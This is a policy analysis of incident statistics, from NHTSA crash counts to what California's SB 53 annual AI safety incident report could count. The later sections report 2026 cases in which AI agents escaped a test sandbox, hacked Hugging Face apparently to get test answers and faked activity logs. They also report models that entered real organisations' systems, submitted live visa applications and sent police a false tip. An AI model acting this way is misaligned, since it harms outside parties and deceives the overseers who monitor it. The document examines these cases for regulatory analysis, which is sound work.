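News headlines often report raw crash counts from the files. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) covers the first two months of Tesla's driverless Cybercab service. Eight crashes could be many or few, depending on how many miles the cars drove. Waymo's driverless cars had 7.4 crashes per million miles in 2021–2024, with no filter for severity. At that rate, eight crashes would correspond to about 1.1 million miles. If the Cybercabs drove only 100,000 miles, their crash rate was more than ten times Waymo's. This comparison is rough because the reporting rules differ.

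Rankings of companies by crash count have the same weakness. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) lists 89 police-reportable crashes for Waymo, 50 for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, including crashes with a safety driver. Waymo would look the most dangerous by count, but it is the only one of the three companies with enough published mileage to calculate a crash rate.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes Tesla's large share of the Level 2 reports more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile. Tesla's telemetry may also detect crashes that other carmakers miss. Readers can't separate these effects from a real difference in safety using the counts alone.

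Crash counts can be hard to interpret even when mileage is available. The newsletter article *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) compares Tesla's crash reports with the company's published mileage for Full Self-Driving. It counts 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployments in January–September 2026, up from about 350 a year earlier, and argues that crashes grew faster than miles. Using airbag crashes was sensible because the 2025 amendment did not change that reporting trigger. But because Tesla withholds the software version, the count may include Autopilot crashes that the mileage does not cover. The claim that Tesla's systems have become less safe than humans also requires a comparable crash rate for human drivers.

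The choice of human benchmark can also change how Waymo compares with human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* calculates about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles nationally, roughly half the rate that Teoh and colleagues use. Teoh and colleagues count every driver involved, so a two-car crash counts twice, and they exclude freeways. Waymo's rate of 1.28 is 39% lower than the national figure but 68% lower than theirs.

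Even the word "crash" can mislead. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* presents one NHTSA report from Dallas as a collision with a fixed object. According to its summary, the car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one of the two riders reported seeking medical care. The incident may deserve NHTSA's attention, but driving over a pothole would not count as a collision under Jang's criteria.

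*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) usefully distinguishes monitoring incidents from comparing systems. NHTSA designed its order only for monitoring, but it publishes company names beside crash counts, so readers will compare the companies.

### What names and individual rows made possible

Several of the corrections above required access to individual reports. Teoh and colleagues read what had happened in each incident, so they could remove parking-lot incidents and contacts too minor to report. Because the files named the companies, Jang could discover that Waymo and Cruise filled in the same field differently. Neither error would have been visible in a yearly total.

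Individual rows also show what kinds of events a total includes. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, identified a Tesla report filed as an ADS crash but classified as a remote-operator collision. In a yearly ADS total, it would count as another self-driving crash. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that journalists identified three more fatal crashes from the redacted files. A total could include those deaths, but readers could not use it to connect them to a driver-assistance system.

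The crash data are most clearly useful when combined with a company's mileage. Police-reportable crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars rose from 16 in 2023 to 47 in 2024, but the cars' mileage grew from about 9 million to 40 million, so the crash rate fell by a third, from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles. Cruise had 38 such crashes in 2023, more than twice as many as Waymo, but outsiders cannot tell whether its crash rate was higher because they lack comparable mileage for Cruise.

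## California's annual report on AI safety incidents, due from 2027

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It covers "frontier developers", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones can be fined for failing to do so, by up to $1 million per violation. Smaller developers therefore have less reason to comply, so their incidents are more likely to be missing from the total.

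The compulsory count also excludes incidents involving models below the computing threshold, even if the models are risky. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, gave the example of DeepSeek's models at the time, which were below the threshold even though US government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. If the Legislature adopts a new definition, incident counts from before and after the change will not be directly comparable.

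### The four kinds of incident

A critical safety incident must fit one of four descriptions. The table compares their enacted wording with the bill's wording in early July 2025. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output.

| Incident | Further condition in the law | Further condition in the July 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury results | None |
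| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm results | Harm results |
| People lose control of a model | Death or bodily injury results | Death, bodily injury or financial or property damage results |
| A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | The behaviour demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | None |

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as extortion or theft without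 meaningful human oversight.

These conditions exclude some serious events. The theft of a model's weights is not reportable if nobody is hurt, even if the thief sells them. A loss of control in which a model destroys $200 million worth of a company's data is not reportable either, because nobody is injured and the damage is below $1 billion. The July draft would have covered both. Legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, partly by limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing.

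The first annual total may be very small, or zero, but that would not show that little went wrong. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's 2026 hacking incident. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### What a filing contains

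A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. That warning need not go to Cal OES, so the annual report can include the incident only if the developer also reports it to Cal OES.

In the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's floor debate, three business groups object that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days of discovering an incident. The law partly addresses this by letting developers amend their reports, but it does not require them to, whereas NHTSA makes companies update certain fields when they learn something important. Some of California's figures could therefore reflect only what a company knew by the 15-day deadline.

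SB 53 requires the reporting form to include four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- "a short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model, meaning use by the developer itself

Only some of these items can be counted. The dates give a count per month, the reasons probably place each incident in one of the four kinds, and the last item is a yes or no, but the description is free text. The list omits the cause, the number of people harmed, the financial loss, the model involved and whether the developer has fixed the problem. It also omits the developer's name, although Cal OES could hardly review a filing without it.

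Suppose developers file six reports in a year. Cal OES could use the three countable items to report that two incidents happened in the first half of the year and four in the second, that five involved deception and one a loss of control, and that four were associated with internal use. Readers would not learn whether the same model was involved each time, or whether the deception lasted minutes or months. ENISA's telecom form supports much more detailed statistics because it includes cause codes and user estimates.

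SB 53 requires at least four items in each report and doesn't stop Cal OES from asking for more. Its staff could also read the incident descriptions and assign codes for cause and severity, much as European authorities do with outages. With only a few filings, this would take little time.

Funding may matter more if many members of the public file reports. The floor analysis cites an estimate that Cal OES's work under the law could cost in the low millions of dollars a year. That work includes reviewing filings, receiving developers' risk assessments and producing the annual report. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher whose work influenced the law, told CalMatters that its effect would depend heavily on the agencies enforcing it and the resources they receive.

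### From a filing to the annual report

Suppose a developer discovers on 3 November 2027 that a model it uses internally has been hiding its actions from the company's monitoring software, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code requires the developer to report this by 18 November, 15 days later. The developer can file through a confidential portal that members of the public also use. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* lists the portal under the heading of the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center.

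Cal OES must review the developer's filing, but SB 53 sets no deadline or procedure for the review. Cal OES does not have to check the developer's account independently, interview anyone or decide whether the incident meets the definition.

A journalist cannot obtain the filing with a records request because it is exempt from the California Public Records Act. The exemption also covers whistleblower reports and the summaries of internal-use risk assessments that large developers send Cal OES, normally every three months. California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify such limits on public access, and the Legislature found that disclosing these documents could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident.

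The exemption has no end date, so a filing stays exempt even after the developer has fixed the flaw it describes. The finding doesn't mention trade secrets, which seem to be a secondary reason for keeping the filings confidential.

Cal OES must then include the incident in its yearly report. SB 53 requires "anonymized and aggregated information" but defines neither term. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an earlier analysis for a July hearing, says the summaries would not reveal who reported an incident or which large developer it concerned. Cal OES will probably interpret "anonymized" the same way, but removing names may not hide a developer's identity when so few companies could have filed a report.

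SB 53 bars the annual report from including information that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that another law keeps secret. These exclusions should have little effect on totals, because a count of five deception cases, for example, wouldn't reveal how any model works. They matter more if Cal OES wants to describe individual incidents, as ENISA does with its anonymised examples.

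Readers may not be able to tell when Cal OES has left something out. A developer that redacts a safety document SB 53 requires it to publish must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full version for five years. Cal OES has no such duty, but it could reasonably do the same, for example by stating that it had omitted two incidents from a table for security reasons.

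### How the public can get the report

SB 53 requires Cal OES to "produce" the report and "transmit" it to the Legislature and the Governor, but not to publish it. Public access will therefore depend on California's general rules for agency reports. The Assembly committee's July 2025 amendments would have required the Attorney General to "publish" a summary.

Under the main rule, given in Counsel Stack's *California § 9795* (2026), the agency sends electronic copies of the report to a senior official in each house and to the Legislative Counsel, the Legislature's legal office. The report must include a summary of at most one page, which also goes directly to legislators. The Senate and Assembly record the report's arrival in their journals.

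The Legislative Counsel must list the reports it has received, but doesn't have to give anyone a copy. Under Public.Law's *Government Code section 9795*, it may refer people to the agency that wrote the report or to the California State Library. Public.Law's *Government Code section 10242.5* requires a public website listing the reports that agencies owe, with their due dates and filing dates. In the State of California's entry for the Cal OES report, the date, title and web address are still blank.

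The report will probably be easy to find. Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* lists many of the agency's earlier reports, including several on cybersecurity. SB 53 exempts the filings, but not the annual report, from the Public Records Act, so someone who couldn't find the report online should be able to request it.

The state's website gives 1 January 2027 as the report's due date, but SB 53 requires Cal OES to produce it "beginning" on that day. The same law requires the Department of Technology to act "on or before" 1 January, so the difference in wording may be deliberate. Cal OES could argue that it has until later in 2027, and the lack of a report on 1 January would not prove that it had broken the law.

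### What Cal OES may count

Because the annual report covers only incidents that Cal OES has "reviewed", its total may differ greatly from the number of filings received. For example, developers might send five filings in a year and members of the public 200. Cal OES might review all five from developers and 40 from the public, and decide that three of the developers' filings and one of the public's describe real critical safety incidents.

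| What Cal OES counts | Total |
|---|---|
| All filings received | 205 |
| All filings reviewed | 45 |
| Developers' filings reviewed | 5 |
| Reviewed filings that meet the definition | 4 |

The total of 4 best fits the wording of the law, because the other filings did not describe critical safety incidents. But Cal OES might not want to decide whether each filing qualifies, and could report 45 instead. If it hired more staff the next year and reviewed all the public's filings, that total would rise to 205 even if nothing had changed in AI. Giving separate figures for developers and the public, and for filings received, reviewed and accepted, would avoid most of the confusion without identifying anyone.

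The review date also determines the year in which an incident appears. If a developer discovers an incident on 20 December and files on 4 January, and the filing is reviewed in February, the incident would probably miss a report published that January and appear a year later. A backlog could move several incidents from one year to the next, which matters when the total is small. The first report presumably covers everything reviewed since the law took effect in January 2026.

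SB 53 also encourages developers to report incidents with models below the computing threshold. These do not meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident, because all four descriptions in it concern frontier models. Cal OES will have to decide whether to count them, list them separately or leave them out.

The law does not set categories for the annual report or a minimum number of incidents before Cal OES may publish a figure. A report with only a single total would seem to comply. A detailed report covering causes, types of harm and how long developers took to notice each incident might also comply, as long as it respected the exclusions.

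The first report may settle many of these questions, because later ones will probably copy its format. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list how incident information is sorted among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. They want the law to generate evidence for future policy, and a single total would provide little. One member of the writing group has since joined Cal OES, so the agency has at least one person who has worked on the problem.

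### Filings that could go to Washington instead

Cal OES may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to California's incident rules. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent and must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to California. After notifying Cal OES that it will use this option, a developer complies with California's incident rules by meeting the federal standard, and it violates California law if it fails to do so.

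Letting developers report under a federal standard instead spares them from filing twice, but it could remove incidents from California's total. Suppose five developers each report two incidents a year to Cal OES. If three of them switch to a federal standard that sends reports only to a federal agency, California's count falls from ten to four. Readers could mistake the drop for an improvement in safety unless Cal OES said how many developers had switched. Cal OES could avoid this by arranging to receive copies of the federal filings, but SB 53 does not require it to.

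A suitable federal law may never pass. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, contains incident-reporting requirements similar to those of SB 53, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the bill's prospects as uncertain, partly because of disagreement over whether federal rules should override state laws. If they did, California might stop receiving incident reports, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

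### How one planned summary became two

The idea of a public summary grew out of Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill. He then asked a group of experts to recommend a new approach. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), proposed an "adverse event reporting" system like those in medicine and aviation. The system would collect information that could warn users, guide future regulation and help companies develop better practices.

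The California Report says that the designers of an incident reporting system must decide which events people report, what information they give, who must or may report, and who receives the individual reports or the statistics drawn from them. It favours compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, an approach that SB 53 adopted. It lists possible recipients, including enforcement agencies, other agencies, industry and the public.

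SB 53 originally sent incident filings only to the Attorney General, with no annual summary. In its July analysis, the Assembly committee warned that this might lead other decision-makers to overlook significant risks, and quoted the California Report on the value of combining information about incidents. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, agreed to have the Attorney General publish annual summaries of both incident filings and whistleblower reports.

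By the bill's 5 September version, legislators had moved incident filings and their summary to Cal OES, while the Attorney General kept the whistleblower summary. One question in the July analysis was whether the Attorney General was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat, which may be one reason for the change.

The move may also make developers more candid, because the Attorney General is the official who can sue them for breaking the law. The California Report cites a similar arrangement in aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports for the industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. But California's separation is weaker. SB 53 lets both Cal OES and the Attorney General pass incident filings to other parts of government, so its drafters evidently expected the Attorney General to have some of them.

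### The count of whistleblower reports

The Attorney General must also send a yearly report to the Legislature and the Governor, beginning on 1 January 2027. It must give anonymised and aggregated information about the whistleblower reports that the Attorney General has reviewed. The report has the same exclusions as the Cal OES report, and it must also leave out information that would compromise an employee's confidentiality.

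The count includes only warnings from "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A warning from an engineer with a different job would not be counted, although other whistleblower laws may protect that person. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill's protections, so their warnings would not be counted either. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility.

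Covered employees can report to a federal authority or a manager instead of the Attorney General. Employees may send the Attorney General fewer reports because their company handles concerns well internally or because they fear retaliation, and the total alone doesn't show which.

The difference between the Attorney General's count of employee reports and Cal OES's count of incidents does not show how many incidents developers concealed. An employee may report a serious danger before any incident has happened, or a breach of another part of SB 53, such as a misleading statement about risk. The whistleblower rules also cover a developer's less powerful models. The Attorney General's count would be more useful if it showed how many reports concerned a developer's alleged failure to report an incident.

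### New York, Illinois and counting the same incident twice

New York's first comparable report is due from January 2028. The state enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*, brought it into line with California's law through an amendment signed in March 2026. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the remaining differences as minor but meaningful. One is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, so initial filings there will probably contain less information.

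Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), the law's main innovation is requiring independent third parties to audit developers' safety practices. It is less clear whether Illinois must also produce an annual summary of incidents, so there may not be a third set of figures.

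In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey finds that all three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Similar laws make compliance easier for companies but make it more likely that several states will count the same incident.

SB 53 covers any critical safety incident involving a developer's frontier models, even if it happens outside California and harms no Californian. If New York and Illinois apply their rules as broadly, a developer covered by all three laws would have to report the same incident to each state. A reader who added up the three states' totals could then count five incidents as 15. NHTSA gives reports of the same crash a common identifier, but readers could not identify duplicates from anonymised state totals.

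The totals might not match, because California could finish reviewing one of the five incidents after its annual report and count it the following year, while New York counted it immediately. A reader who saw four incidents in California and five in New York might wrongly think that New York had an additional one.

Duplicates can also arise within California. A developer, a victim and a journalist might all report the same event to Cal OES, and two developers might both file if both their models were involved. Duplicates like these helped distort ENISA's telecom figures for 2021, but Cal OES can see the names and dates, so it should be able to merge duplicate reports before counting them.

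Merging reports across states would require the agencies to cooperate. SB 53 lets Cal OES send filings to the federal government and to "appropriate state agencies", but it doesn't say whether those include agencies in other states. The states could instead ask developers to put the same reference number on every filing about an incident. Each state could then publish the number of its incidents that developers had also reported elsewhere, without naming anyone.

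## Which AI incidents of 2026 California's report could count

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had turned off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. Agents built on the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the test's answers. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible.

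Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Meta disclosed a similar intrusion within days. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini models had entered companies' systems during tests, according to the Indian Express. Anthropic disclosed further cases in October, and *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of them. In one, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's live website. In the other, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

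The public learned of these incidents from the companies or, in one case, from the victim, Hugging Face. None of the news came from an SB 53 filing. The voluntary disclosures were incomplete. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

### Does the Hugging Face case meet the definition?

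Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or damage above $1 billion. The Hugging Face attack caused none of these, so it is reportable only if it fits the fourth kind, deception of the developer. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) divide the definition of this fourth kind into three elements and doubt that the attack meets all three.

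One requirement is that the agents used deception against OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. They did bypass OpenAI's restrictions and try to pass its test with stolen answers, but they may simply have used every available means of solving the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Mission Local has since reported that METR, a nonprofit to which OpenAI gave limited access, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A faked log can mislead whoever monitors it, so this requirement now looks easier to meet. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to get a good score and not to mislead its staff.

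Deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats OpenAI's test as excluded. Arnold and Llerena think the exception arguably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, since "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer. Most of the incidents developers disclosed in 2026 happened during tests, so on KQED's reading Cal OES could exclude them on that basis alone.

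The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest element to satisfy. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial harm, far from the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage that SB 53 describes. Most improvements in a model's abilities also raise the risk somewhat. However, the test is whether the behaviour demonstrates increased risk, which it can do without causing much damage. In CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), the transcript of a hearing on 10 August, OpenAI's John Lindsay calls the attack a real-world example of AI enabling fully autonomous cyberattacks. SB 53 lists such attacks among the routes to catastrophe. The law sets no baseline for measuring an increase in risk, so a developer and a regulator could reasonably disagree.

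The July 2025 draft lacked the catastrophic-risk condition, so under it the case would have depended only on the first two elements. The draft's wording on loss of control might also have covered the case, since Hugging Face presumably spent money on its response.

Requiring all three elements makes a report much less likely. If a company's lawyers gave an incident a 60% chance of meeting each element, and the elements were independent, it would have about a 22% chance of meeting all three. The lawyers may also have to decide before they know the facts. The fifteen days after OpenAI's announcement ended on 5 August, but METR did not publish its findings until late August. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reporting is meant to produce such information, so the duty to report should not depend on a company already having it.

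### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's cases fit the deception category less well than OpenAI's.

| Incident | For reporting | Against reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Three intrusions into real organisations | The models went beyond the test and entered real systems | They used internet access that an outside evaluator had left open by mistake |
| 20 visa applications | The model left its practice environment for a live government site | The government processed none of them, and there is no public evidence that the model deceived Anthropic |
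| False police tip | The model gave false information to people outside the company | It misled the police, while the law requires deception of the developer |

Anthropic's Kyla Guru told the August hearing that one of the models in the intrusions was not a frontier model. Its actions therefore fall outside SB 53's definition, however serious they were.

The police tip also shows how long it can take a regulator to learn of an incident. The model sent the tip in July, and Anthropic detected it in late September and contacted the police in early October. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when an incident is discovered, so a November incident with a similar delay would be reported the next year.

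### What Cal OES told legislators

Two Assembly committees had scheduled the August hearing before the news of the attacks broke. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, whether any reports had reached the agency's portal. Snow gave no number, but said that the agency was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53.

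Snow did not say which condition was missing. OpenAI is well above the law's revenue threshold and trains frontier models, so Snow presumably meant that the attack did not fit the definition of a critical safety incident. But nobody at the hearing seems to have discussed whether it fit the deception category. The Assembly's background paper describes the reporting duty as covering only death, bodily injury and damage above $1 billion. Bauer-Kahan also left out deception when listing the law's requirements, and Snow did not correct the omission. Cal OES may have considered and rejected the deception category, but the transcript doesn't show this.

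Cal OES also took its position before OpenAI had finished investigating. At the hearing, Lindsay declined to give the incident a legal classification and offered to return to the question later.

Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", and that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. Bauer-Kahan probably meant the thresholds for the size of the developer or model, because the narrow definition of an incident came up next, as a second problem. Mission Local interprets them as the thresholds for reporting an incident. Either way, the remark expresses doubt about compliance and isn't evidence that a particular company had broken the law.

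Snow acknowledged that the state knew about the incidents from voluntary disclosures. Cal OES had since briefed developers on their duties under SB 53, and was writing procedures for handling reports and reviewing the thresholds. Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more useful than anything the state would receive under the law.

Cal OES later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Snow had told legislators that these intrusions differed from ordinary cyber threats because no human attacker had directed them. Cal OES's description of the law is true, but it doesn't settle whether the law covers the Hugging Face case, because a law can exclude ordinary hacks of AI companies and still cover an AI model that hacks someone else.

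Cal OES does not seem to have published a count of filings by early December 2026, so the annual report may contain the first official figure.

### What a count of zero could mean

If Cal OES treats the year's other incidents as it treated the Hugging Face attack, its first report could show few incidents or none. Yet *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor's own office, refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A count of zero could have several causes, and would reflect the reporting threshold as well as what happened during the year.

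| Possible reason for a zero | Evidence from 2026 | Figure that would help readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES decided that no filing met the definition | It said the Hugging Face attack did not | Filings reviewed and rejected |
| Developers decided that their incidents were not reportable | They make the first decision, and the definition is disputed | Incidents that developers discussed with Cal OES without filing |
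| Developers had not noticed their incidents | Anthropic found its three intrusions only after OpenAI's disclosure | Time from each incident to its discovery |
| Developers knew of reportable incidents but did not file | Bauer-Kahan questioned compliance, but no violation is publicly known | Late filings and penalties |
| Cal OES had not yet reviewed the filings | It has published no count | Filings received and awaiting review |

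Developers have some reason not to file in doubtful cases. As Hoefer points out, a candid report can set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. That information helps prevent the next incident, but it could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Cal OES may have trouble challenging a decision not to file if only the developer has the logs.

California's count can also stay at zero while incidents become more common. Suppose models break into outside systems 40 times in one year and 80 times in the next, without injuring anyone or deceiving their developers. California would report zero both times. Legislators wrote in SB 53 that timely reports let the government monitor and respond to dangerous new capabilities as they emerge (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and reporting zero in both years would not serve that purpose.

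A small total above zero would also need explanation, because it is unclear what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face attack extended to accounts on several other online services, so Cal OES could count one incident or several. The 20 visa applications could also count as one incident or 20.

### Proposals to widen the duty

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had not supported before Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI would define these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would probably qualify, and Anthropic's three intrusions might too. The visa applications and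 the police tip probably would not, since neither seems to have involved getting past security controls.

The proposal could raise the count by making more incidents reportable and by making developers look for them. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, the head of an AI company, argues that the cost of monitoring could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepts that the safeguards may be necessary.

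OpenAI made the request in the final days of California's legislative session, and the definition was still under discussion in September. On 18 September, the Governor of California signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which directed the state's Government Operations Agency to consult Cal OES and recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The agency was to consider updating the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", covering those that large developers had recently reported. The order did not change what developers must file. The recommendations could form the basis of a special legislative session, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026).

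In their Carnegie report of 10 November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, which they expect to become more frequent and more consequential. Asking for more detail in each filing would make the annual report more informative without changing the number of incidents it counts, whereas a wider definition of a reportable incident would change both.

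The state released its recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The governor's summary proposes to "expand safety incident reporting" but does not specify which additional incidents companies would have to report. It also proposes independent testing throughout a model's development, which could uncover incidents that developers would otherwise miss. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

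Legislators could borrow a federal definition. In October, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. Hoefer explains that such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, and thinks the visa applications look much like one. The guidance also provides for sharing near misses, which could add many events to a count.

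Arnold and Llerena would keep deception and loss of control as grounds for a report. A developer would also report its own security failures and unexpected events that reveal advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking. They want an agency to have the power to refine these rules over time. This would keep the definition current, but each revision could create another break in the statistical series.

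### A break after the first edition

If legislators widen the definition in 2027, the first annual report will probably not be comparable with later ones. Suppose 12 incidents in every half-year meet the new definition, and only one of them also meets the old one. The total for 2026 is two. If the new definition takes effect on 1 July 2027, the total is 13 for 2027 and 24 for 2028. The published count rises twelvefold from 2026 to 2028 without any change in the models.

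The count could rise even without a new law, because Cal OES has now explained the reporting duty to developers and the events of 2026 have given them reason to search their logs. To separate these effects from those of a new definition, Cal OES could mark which later incidents would have met the 2026 rules. It could also apply any new definition to the incidents already public from 2026, to give readers a partial baseline for the new series.

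## Whether a report about a handful of companies can be anonymous and useful

A company's identity is easiest to hide when many companies could have filed the report. Of the three systems, California's has the smallest group of reporting companies, and the state has promised to hide their identities.

| | ENISA (telecoms) | NHTSA | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible reporters | Operators in 28 countries | 106 named companies | A handful of large developers and perhaps a few smaller ones |
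| Incidents a year | 188 in 2024 | About 1,000 ADS crashes, plus Level 2 crashes | Not yet known, possibly none |
| Information hidden | Operator and country | Personal details and up to three other fields | Developer's identity and anything the law excludes |
| Hidden from | The public and other countries' authorities | The public and state governments | The public |
| Form of release | Yearly totals and online charts | Monthly files with one row per report | Yearly report to the Legislature and Governor |
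| Legal limits on content | NIS2 requires countries' summaries to be anonymised and aggregated | No personal or confidential business information | Nothing that compromises trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that another law keeps secret |

ENISA keeps telecom incident records anonymous even among regulators. National authorities can search the records in its tool, but the records do not refer to countries or providers, according to Malatras and colleagues. California's anonymity mainly affects the public. Cal OES can send complete filings to legislators and other agencies, though under the text of SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack, it must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security.

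### From six candidates to one

SB 53 defines the companies it covers by thresholds and does not list them, so the exact number that could report incidents is uncertain. Suppose there are six, and Cal OES's report contains one incident. The details below are invented.

| What a reader knows | Candidates left | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One incident happened | 6 | Any of the six could have filed |
| A model deceived its developer | 4 | Two developers' models only answer questions and never act on their own |
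| The incident involved internal use | 2 | Two of the four run such agents only for customers |
| One of the remaining two described a similar incident in a blog post | 1 or 2 | The post probably describes the same incident, but the other developer may have stayed silent about its own |

Everything in the second and third rows could come from a report that never mentions a company.

How strongly the blog post points to its author depends on how often developers announce such incidents. Suppose a developer that files a report also announces the incident 80% of the time, and a developer that has not filed has a 10% chance of announcing something similar that was not reportable. If the post's author filed the report, the chance of seeing a post from that developer and none from the other is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the other developer filed it, the chance is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The two were equally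 likely at the start, so the probability that the author filed is

$$\frac{0.72}{0.72 + 0.02} \approx 97\%$$

With less favourable assumptions, say 50% and 30%, the answer is 70%. Both figures are far above the one in six the reader started with.

Competitors can identify who filed a report more easily than the public can, because each developer knows whether it filed it. If only two developers could have filed the report, the one that did not knows that the other did.

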